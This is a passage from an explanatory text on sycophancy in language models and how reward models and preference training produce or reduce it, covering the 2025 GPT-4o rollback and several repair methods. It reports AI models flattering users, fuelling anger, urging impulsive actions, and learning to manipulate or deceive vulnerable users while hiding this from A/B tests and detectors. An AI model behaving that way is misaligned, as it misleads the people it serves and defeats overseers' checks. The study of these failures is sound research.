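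More specific questions can still fail if raters don't recognise what they are looking for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. They distinguished soothing the user, offering another perspective, and endorsing the user's account of events or judgement of other people. Compared with having no role, the model soothed more in both roles, but endorsed more as a friend and less as a therapist.

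The researchers then asked 94 adults without clinical training to mark nine specific behaviours in a sample of these replies and to rate each reply's helpfulness. The friend and therapist replies scored almost the same for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so the overall rating did not reveal endorsement. Marking specific behaviours worked only somewhat better. By majority vote, participants identified 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

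The reliability of a single rater was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement, where 1 means perfect agreement. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 6 such raters for soothing and about 27 for endorsement. Training raters may be cheaper than hiring 27, though even the clinically trained pair reached a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. These ratings also don't show whether the endorsement was deserved.

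Written justifications let researchers see whether a rater noticed the problem. When Li and colleagues tried their three-part definition of sycophancy on 48 conversations, three annotators judged each condition separately, cited the passage that supported their judgement and gave a short reason. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final verdict 86.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. It was highest for whether the reply had weakened its grounding in evidence (0.72) and lowest for whether the user had given a cue (0.46). Two of the annotators were co-authors of the paper, and no comparison group worked without giving reasons, so the trial can't show how much the writing helped. Raters can also invent a reason after choosing the reply they enjoyed, though this is harder when they have to give a specific fact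 or quote a sentence.

### Live reactions and the GPT-4o update

Collecting ratings through a thumbs-up button goes against nearly all of the practices above. The person who wrote the prompt rates the response, usually right away, without a reference answer and with one click for both accuracy and tone. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these clicks a larger role in training.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

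The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or a version trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

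A small example shows how such a change could work. Suppose the primary reward scores the correcting reply to the candle plan 0.5 above the approving one, while the thumbs reward scores it 1 below. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the correcting reply leads by

$$0.5(1-w) - w$$

Without the thumbs reward, the approving reply trails the other by 0.5. Once $w$ exceeds one third, the approving reply leads, although the primary reward's scores for the two replies have not changed. If the starting model writes both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 5, the approving reply's share after training rises from 8% at $w = 0$ to 62% at $w = 0.4$.

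OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model generally did well on standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, and they responded favourably compared with other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

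The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on user feedback. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users rate flattering responses highly during training, they will probably do so during the test as well.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users adjust the model's personality. In its fuller account, four days after the rollback began, it added plans to test for sycophancy before release and to offer users an optional trial phase. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, giving hands-on testing more weight, and announcing known limitations of updates. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up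 and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, saying that they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the update. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users whose feedback could be won that way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows only that training can produce this behaviour. The result also exposes a weakness of A/B tests, since manipulation of 2% of users would appear as a rise of at most two percentage points in the overall approval rate.

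### A form for the candle plan

A form for collecting considered ratings of the candle plan could show raters the cost table first, and the replies only after they have done the sum. The form below adds six steps to the plain choice. The times are assumptions, and the costs use the rate of about 20 dollars an hour that Naveed and Fain offered their participants.

| Step | Approving reply | Correcting reply | Extra minutes | Extra cost per pair (US dollars) |
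|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the replies: did you write this plan, and what does each box earn or lose? | No; loses £3 | No; loses £3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| How correct is the advice, from 1 to 5? Quote the sentence that decided it. | 1: "ready to launch" | 5: the sentence about the £3 loss | 2 | 0.67 |
| How well does the tone suit this user, from 1 to 5? | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Which compliments has the plan earned? | "Creative", perhaps; "thorough", no | The care in the branding, yes | 1 | 0.33 |
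| Which reply would you stand by, how strongly, and because of which fact? | | Much better: it finds the loss | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| The user launched at £20, sold 100 boxes and lost £300. Choose again. | | Much better | 1 | 0.33 |

If a plain choice takes two minutes and the full form takes ten, rating 30,000 pairs at 20 dollars an hour costs 100,000 dollars with the full form, compared with 20,000 for plain choices. Preparing reference answers and outcomes costs extra. Skilled raters also cost more. Wen and colleagues paid 3 dollars for each correct three-minute judgement, or 60 dollars an hour, and at that rate the full form would cost 300,000 dollars.

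The developer doesn't need to prepare anything for the tone question, but needs a plan whose arithmetic somebody has checked for the first question and a believable outcome for the last. A rater who read that the user lost £300 would also know which answer the developer expects, so some outcomes should favour the approving reply, such as the box selling for £35.

A cheaper arrangement is to collect plain choices for all 30,000 pairs and have different raters complete the full form for a random 3,000 of them. At 20 dollars an hour, this costs 30,000 dollars. The pairs rated both ways would show how often the quick and slower choices differ, and whether the differences are concentrated in pairs where one reply praises the user more.

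## Testing and repairing the reward model

Many developers start from a reward model that someone else trained, on ratings they can't collect again. They can at least test it easily, because it scores any reply they write. The hard part is writing two replies that differ only in flattery. The approving and correcting replies to the candle plan don't meet this requirement, because they also differ in how they treat the £3 loss. The replies in the two-worlds example come closer, because both point out the loss and only one adds warm sentences. Researchers call two versions of a reply a counterfactual pair if they differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

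### Adding flattery to a reply

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o produced such pairs in three steps:

1. It answered a question that expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"
2. It rewrote the answer to agree more with the user, by validating their perspective and mirroring their language.
3. It rewrote that version again, removing anything meant to be agreeable.

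The test compares only the second and third versions. A language model that adds a compliment may also tidy the prose or change its length, so comparing the flattering version with the untouched original would mix the effects of flattery and rewriting. Comparing two rewritten versions cancels some of this error.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the flattering version in pair $i$ minus the score of the plain one, and let $H_i$ be 1 if most human raters preferred the flattering version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

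$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the flattering version higher, and miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from the human majority's. A reward model can have the same skew as human raters and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if raters prefer the flattering version in only the first two of four pairs and the reward model scores it higher in only the last two, both have a skew of 50%, but the model's rankings are the opposite of the raters' in every pair, so its miscalibration is 100%.

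The researchers tested four open reward models and three commercial models acting as AI judges on five features: flattery, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models favoured it about as often. The AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges could introduce a liking for flattery that the raters didn't have.

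Although the reward models' skew was similar to people's, they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. Much of this may be noise in the human judgements. On the 85 flattery pairs with a clear majority, an average of 74.1% of the raters sided with it. If three raters chose at random, the average would be 75%, though the comparison is approximate because raters could also declare a tie. The 50% may therefore mean that most raters hardly cared about such mild edits, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with a majority that arose by chance.

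The edits also change praise and agreement together. The paper's example of a flattering reply tells the user that they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful. If the score rises, the test can't show whether praise or agreement raised it. It also can't show whether the approval was earned, because the questions are matters of opinion and have no answer key. The method assumes that the edit changes nothing else that matters, and it takes the human majority as the standard.

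### Adding a user's guess to a question

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user when no praise is involved. They kept only multiple-choice questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. Then they added a right or wrong guess by the user and checked whether the model still scored the correct answer highest or favoured the guess. Because the correct answers are known, the test can separate a liking for agreement from a judgement of quality. A good reward model should agree with 0% of the wrong guesses and 100% of the right ones.

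| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong guess | Agrees with a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model has the best result in the last column, but it also agrees with most wrong guesses. The three Skywork models were trained the same way from different language models, and their agreement with wrong guesses ranges from 23.7% to 43.1%. The starting model therefore seems to affect how sycophantic a reward model becomes, even when the ratings are the same.

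### Training on pairs in which flattery loses

The most direct repair is to train the reward model on more data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers took existing preference pairs in which neither reply showed the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs, with the original winner still preferred. For the candle plan, the correcting reply might have beaten a vague reply about packaging. In the new pair, it beats the same vague reply with compliments added.

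Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, by more than 22 percentage points, but it rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

The researchers explain the rise as overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models already favoured flattering versions slightly less often than people did. In the 500 new pairs, flattery appears only in the losing reply, so the easiest pattern to learn is that flattery makes a reply worse. That would help a reward model that strongly favours flattery, but it lowered these models' skew towards flattery by another 7.9 points, moving them further from the human raters.

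The rise is also too small to be sure of. The 95% confidence interval for the change in miscalibration runs from a fall of 11.0 points to a rise of 18.7, and the interval for the change in skew also includes zero. Because the human majorities are so close to chance, a test of 100 pairs could easily miss a real improvement.

The extra label in this method always marks the flattering version as the loser. Nobody checks whether the praise was deserved, so "thorough" counts as a fault whether the candle box sells at a loss or at a profit. The flattery experiment didn't include two other kinds of pair that could teach something more useful. If compliments appeared equally often on the winning and losing sides, the reward model could learn that they carry no information about quality. If praise won when the work was good and lost when it was bad, the reward model could learn to tell deserved praise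 from undeserved praise, but somebody would have to judge the work first.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score

A developer can also look for signs of sycophancy in the reward model's activations and lower the score when they appear. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The probe produces a sycophancy score $S$, positive for replies that look sycophantic and negative for those that don't, and the adjusted reward is

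$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y)$$

Suppose the approving reply to the candle plan has a reward of 1.4 and a sycophancy score of 2, while the correcting reply has a reward of 1.0 and a sycophancy score of −1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the approving reply's reward falls to 1.0 and the correcting reply's rises to 1.2, so the correcting reply now ranks higher. Papadatos and Freedman chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across replies to the same prompt, which meant the original reward still counted for more.

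About 400 labelled examples were enough to train the probe. The first set contained survey questions on which the user stated an opinion, and any agreement counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on these alone would also penalise a reply for agreeing that the Earth is round. So Papadatos and Freedman added questions with known answers, where a reply counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They also added feedback on poems, which counted as sycophantic if it echoed the user's stated liking or dislike but not if it was more neutral, regardless of how good the poem was.

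The adjusted reward was tested by asking a language model for feedback on poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often each stated opinion made the feedback more positive than it was with no opinion. The positivity gap is the rate for "like" minus the rate for "dislike", and a model that ignores the user's opinion should have a gap near zero. For Starling-LM, an open chat model, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

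They then used best-of-$N$ selection on up to 32 replies. With UltraRM, an open reward model trained on a mix of human and AI preferences, the gap grew as $N$ increased, but with the adjusted reward it shrank. Starling-RM, which learned only from AI preferences, narrowed the gap even without the adjustment, and the adjustment narrowed it further. So selecting replies with a reward model doesn't always make them more sycophantic.

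This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the probe's training data included examples of poem feedback and the experiment selected replies without training a policy. Papadatos and Freedman also left the study of any loss in other qualities for later work. If the probe reacted to approval of any kind, the approving reply would lose the same 0.4 even when the candle box sold for £35 and the approval was accurate.

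### Removing the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues measured that cost. They found a direction for agreement with the user's guess in the same way as Vennemeyer and colleagues, from a difference between average activations, and scaled it to length 1. They then removed whatever part of the activations $h$ lies along this direction $p$:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of activations, $r = w \cdot h$, the new reward is

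$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

This is again a subtraction, with $p \cdot h$ as the sycophancy score and the reward model's own weight on agreement, $w \cdot p$, in place of $\lambda$. The method can therefore cancel a reward for agreement but can't turn it into a penalty.

They tested five reward models on four sets of questions. For questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a guess, they counted how often a wrong guess misled it. For questions that it had answered incorrectly, they counted how often a right guess put it right. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, removing the direction changed the two rates as follows:

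| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by a wrong guess | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Put right by a right guess | 51.1% | 27.0% |

The repair removed about four times as much useful agreement as harmful agreement. In the worst case, the AllenAI model on school mathematics, wrong guesses misled the reward model more often than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%), and right guesses helped it far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). The same technique worked much better against biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty.

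One reason is that the direction's label distinguishes only agreement from disagreement, not whether the user is right, so removing the direction should affect agreement with both right and wrong guesses. But a better label might not be enough. Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish agreement with right guesses from agreement with wrong ones, using the reward models' final-layer activations. The AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.77. Vennemeyer and colleagues had found values above 0.97 for a similar distinction in the middle layers of language models that write replies.

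The two results may be compatible, because the information could be present in a reward model's middle layers and fade by the last one. Papadatos and Freedman used activations from layer 16, well before the last layer. A natural next test would be to train a probe there with labels for whether the user was right. The test should measure lost agreement with correct users as well as reduced sycophancy, and whether the reward has shifted to some other surface feature.

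### Separate scoring heads

The head of a reward model is its last part, which turns activations into a score. A reward model can have two heads, one meant to capture quality and the other the unwanted feature. During training, their scores are added together to predict the rater's choice. The developer then discards the unwanted-feature head and trains the policy on the quality head's scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes ODIN, a 2024 reward model that uses this design to counter length bias.

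The target for a length head is easy to specify because a computer can count words. A flattery head would need labels for flattery that distinguish earned from unearned praise. Without such labels, the split in the score would be as arbitrary as the one between $v$ and $b$ in the two-worlds example. ODIN's design shows how to discard an unwanted part of the score once someone has identified it, but its results on length are not evidence that it would work for sycophancy.

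### Causal reward models

Wang and colleagues propose a reward model whose score wouldn't change if a reply differed only in an irrelevant feature. They call this property counterfactual invariance. Training for it directly would require pairs that differ in nothing else, which are hard to make, so they use a weaker condition that needs only a label for the feature. Replies with the feature and replies without it should have similar distributions of scores. The training loss becomes

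$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}(P_0, P_1)$$

The first term is the usual loss for preference pairs. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of scores without and with the feature. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart these distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

To test this on sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen reply in 80% of pairs and to the rejected reply in the other 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs and used each one to train a policy, which wrote 50 replies to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 replies contained the phrase.

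| Reward model | All 50 replies contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Causal, comparing all replies together | 62.64% |
| Causal, comparing chosen and rejected replies separately | 19.78% |

The first causal version penalises a reward model even when it scores every reply correctly. Suppose the correct score is 1 for every chosen reply and 0 for every rejected reply. The phrase appears in the chosen reply four times out of five, so replies with the phrase should average 0.8 and replies without it should average 0.2. The first version forces the two groups to have similar scores. The second version avoids this problem by comparing chosen replies only with other chosen replies, and rejected replies only with other rejected replies.

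That comparison relies on the rater's choice being sound. The choices in this experiment were sound because the researchers decided which replies were correct. In ordinary data, a flattered rater may have chosen the approving reply, and the method would then treat it as good.

The phrase could still appear in most replies after the fall to 19.78%, because the measure counts only prompts for which all 50 replies contain it. If every reply had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for about 22% of prompts. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the phrase may appear in far fewer than 97% of replies, but the published measure can't show how many. The user's suggested answer was also correct in these prompts, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the method can weaken a habit of repeating a phrase, but not that it can remove false agreement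 while keeping true agreement.

Prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer are a better test. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses such prompts, and in the worst case an ordinary reward model chose the better reply 47% of the time, slightly less often than random scores did (49%). The paper's proposed remedy tries to isolate the part of the model's representation that the bias doesn't affect, and it was more robust to changes in the amount of sycophancy in the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the representation, into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that scores became less sensitive to sycophancy.

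*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to part of a public preference dataset, then tested reward models on replies that were "flattering but wrong". The ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when much of the data contained the phrase. In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the bias themselves, so they know what an unbiased result would look like. With real ratings, a developer has to decide which part of the liking for approval is a bias before any of these methods can remove it.

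### Inspecting individual features

An ordinary reward model gives no reasons for its scores. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one that breaks each score into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features found in this way often correspond to recognisable topics or tones. The reward is a weighted sum of them,

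$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $w_i$ is its weight, which the reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o then describes each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

One feature, which GPT-4o described as guidance and support, has a weight of 0.00036, so it raises the score whenever it is active, whatever else the reply contains. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of 0.00080, and one for offensive language has a weight of −0.00083. A feature's effect on a particular reply also depends on $z_i$, so the weights alone don't show which feature affects the score more.

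This is not a measure of how much the reward model likes flattery. The texts that activate the feature include a friendly "Take care!" and an offer of further help, but also a remark about how to write a good story. The reply that corrects the candle plan, guiding the user through changing the price, might activate it as much as the approving reply does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people care about.

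A developer can change a weight by hand without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues did this for a feature related to safety, the scores of safe replies to safety questions rose and other scores hardly moved. They did not try it on the guidance feature. Lowering that feature's weight would reduce the reward for support in every reply that activates it, including support that helps the user accept the correction.

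*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features by the difference between how often they are active in preferred replies and in rejected ones. It keeps the 128 features that lean most towards preferred replies and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. A small network then scores a reply by its alignment with those 256 features' directions. With about 1,000 training pairs, it identified the better answer 93.6% of the time on a test of truthfulness. Liu and colleagues also tested it on safety, but not on sycophancy.

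The choice of pairs would matter most in adapting this method to flattery. If raters who enjoyed compliments chose the preferred replies, a feature for compliments could be counted among those that raise the score. It would be more useful to compare praise for sound plans with the same praise for plans that lose £3 a box, because any feature that distinguished the two would have to reflect whether the praise was earned.

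## Correcting the reward while the policy is trained

None of these repairs reliably removes a reward model's bias towards approval, and training can turn any remaining bias into a large change in behaviour. A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct the reward during training, either by subtracting a penalty for agreement or by replacing the single score with several narrower ones. The size of the penalty needed depends on how much training amplifies the bias.

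### How a small bias grows

Suppose users state a false belief. The starting model agrees with it in 30 of every 100 replies and corrects it in the other 70. The reward model gives every agreeing reply a score of 1.0 and every correcting reply 0.5. This gap of 0.5 is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means 62% of raters would choose the agreeing reply.

Training with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the pressure $\beta$ is 2, each agreeing reply, with a reward of 1, gets a weight of $e^2 = 7.39$, and each correcting reply, with a reward of 0.5, gets a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$. The 30 agreeing replies have a total weight of 222 and the 70 correcting replies have a total weight of 190, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%.

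Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over the starting model's replies. The rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[A]$ before training and $\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}] / \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$ afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

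The numerator is a covariance, which is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. In the example it is 0.98, and dividing it by 4.12 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$. Here $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, so a model that is sure of its facts changes little under moderate pressure. Strong pressure can still overcome this protection, as these results for a gap of 0.5 show:

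| Pressure $\beta$ | Agreement after training, starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 2 | 54% | 3% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

When the pressure is light, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. Agreement therefore rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative. For the original example, the approximation gives a change of 21 points, while the exact answer is 24.

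Best-of-$N$ selection follows a similar rule, but it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. With four replies, the system returns an agreeing one unless all four are corrections, so agreement rises from 30% to $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$. It would still rise to 76% if the gap between the scores were only 0.01, whereas training at $\beta = 2$ would then barely move the policy from 30%.

These results assume that training finds the best possible policy. Real algorithms only approximate that policy, and they can also exploit the reward model's errors on unusual replies, which the theorems don't cover.

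### From ratings to the reward gap

The reward gap compares agreeing replies with correcting ones, so its source is the pairs that set one against the other. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the ratings exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning a mixed pair:

$$\text{reward gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

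where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when only one of two replies in HH-RLHF agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time. If that figure applied to every mixed pair, the gap would be 0.32. A policy that started at 30% agreement would reach 45% at a pressure of 2 and 68% at a pressure of 5.

A few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins, so counting wins isn't enough to find the reward gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing replies then win 63% of mixed pairs overall, but the reward gap is −0.16.

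Training reduces agreement here only at pressures below about 0.04. At a pressure of 2, the absurd replies have almost disappeared, the persuasive ones remain, and agreement has risen from 30% to 68%. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected it to fall. It is safer to compare $m_1$ with $m_0$ at the pressure the developer plans to use.

The Bradley–Terry model never fits real ratings exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of a poor fit. Let $B$ be the average log-odds in the real ratings, and $\varepsilon$ the average error in the model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs. If all those win rates, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

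$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $B = 0.5$ and win rates between 20% and 80%, the gap must be positive if the predictions are off by less than 8 percentage points on average. Otherwise, the reward model could favour corrections even though the raters favoured agreement.

### Measuring the gap

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, the test set that Sharma and colleagues built. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 replies.

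The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but the agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. This rate was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers acknowledge that the instructions to support the user may also have produced warmer or more confident prose, so part of the measured gap could be a liking for that style. Some questions also have no false belief to endorse, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

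In the second part of the test, the researchers checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then used best-of-$N$ selection on replies from a different model that had received no instructions to agree or correct. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap.

This is good evidence that a gap measured on artificial replies carries over to ordinary ones. The researchers did not examine the ratings behind the reward models, so the result is not evidence about where the gap came from. It may also help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that selection made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common.

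### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Shapira and colleagues next ask how to stop the increase while changing as little else as possible. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that exactly one such policy exists, and that ordinary training produces it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing reply:

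$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example, $m_1 = e^2$ and $m_0 = e^1$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\log e = 0.5$. The penalty cancels the gap and agreement returns to 30%. Any two agreeing replies keep the same relative probabilities as after ordinary training, as do any two corrections. The policy therefore still learns to prefer corrections that explain the £3 loss in the candle plan more clearly.

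The formula needs something to detect agreement during training, such as an AI judge or a linear probe. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing replies. It might catch "ready to launch" but overlook a reply that helps with the candle packaging and never mentions the loss. At the start, 24% of all replies show agreement that the detector catches and 6% show agreement that it misses. Only the first group pays the penalty, so the second keeps its full advantage:

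| | Pressure 2 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with no penalty | 54% | 98% |
| With a penalty of 0.5 and a perfect detector | 30% | 30% |
| With a penalty of 0.5 and a detector that misses a fifth | 37% | 93% |
| Share of that remaining agreement which the detector misses | 40% | 97% |

At a pressure of 2, agreement settles at 37%, and the share of it that the detector misses grows from 20% to 40%. At a pressure of 10, the penalty does almost nothing except replace open agreement with agreement the detector can't recognise.

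A developer who used the detector to check the result would also overestimate the improvement. At a pressure of 2, detected agreement would fall from 43% to 22%, while true agreement fell from 54% to 37%.

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so somebody or something has to identify them. A developer who can't do this might penalise agreement everywhere. If the starting model agrees with users' true beliefs 70% of the time, and the scores are again 1.0 and 0.5, ordinary training at a pressure of 2 would raise this to 86%. The penalty would hold it at 70%, which loses 16 points of deserved agreement.

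Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt also takes a lot of computation, because it means sampling and scoring many replies each time. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement unchanged, but agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. For example, two equally common prompts might both start at 30% agreement, one with a gap of 1 and the other with no gap. At a pressure of 2, a shared penalty of about 0.6 leaves agreement at 49% on the first and 11% on the second.

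They did not test the penalty in training. In the closest experiment, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a probe's score during best-of-$N$ selection. The guarantee is also only that agreement will not rise, so a policy that began at 30% stays there. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that three open models were already nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. A larger penalty would reduce agreement (to 14% in the example, with a value of 1), but a developer would then be choosing a level of agreement, and the proof does not show what that level should be.

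### Splitting the reward into parts

A single penalty can't distinguish a policy that gives in to an insistent user from one that changes its answer because the user supplied a good reason. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on this distinction. Explaining how a drug moves through the body counts as evidence, while only mentioning being a doctor and expecting the model to agree counts as pressure.

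For a question $Q$, let $C$ and $C'$ be two sets of evidence that support opposite answers, and let $P$ be a statement that applies pressure. The researchers want a policy that meets two conditions:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid C, Q), \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

The candle seller might add that, as an experienced shopkeeper, they know the plan is sound. The verdict should stay the same when that sentence is added, under the first condition, and should change when the price is raised from £20 to £35, under the second. A policy that condemned every business plan would meet the first condition but fail the second.

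The training data contains 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. One group concerns whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One set of evidence describes a Finnish pilot in which recipients kept working, and the other cites research that such schemes reduce labour supply. The user always speaks in favour, as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. In one reply from before training, the model called the supposed laureate "absolutely right" even though it had been given the unfavourable evidence.

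To score a reply, the researchers first have the model answer from the same evidence without any pressure. A small classifier then estimates the probability that this baseline answer implies the reply and the probability that it contradicts it. The table shows how four of the five terms would score three replies to the candle plan, using invented probabilities and equal weights. In this example, the baseline answer is that the plan isn't ready because it loses £3 a box.

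| Term | How it works | "Ready to launch" | "It loses £3 a box" | "There are points on both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
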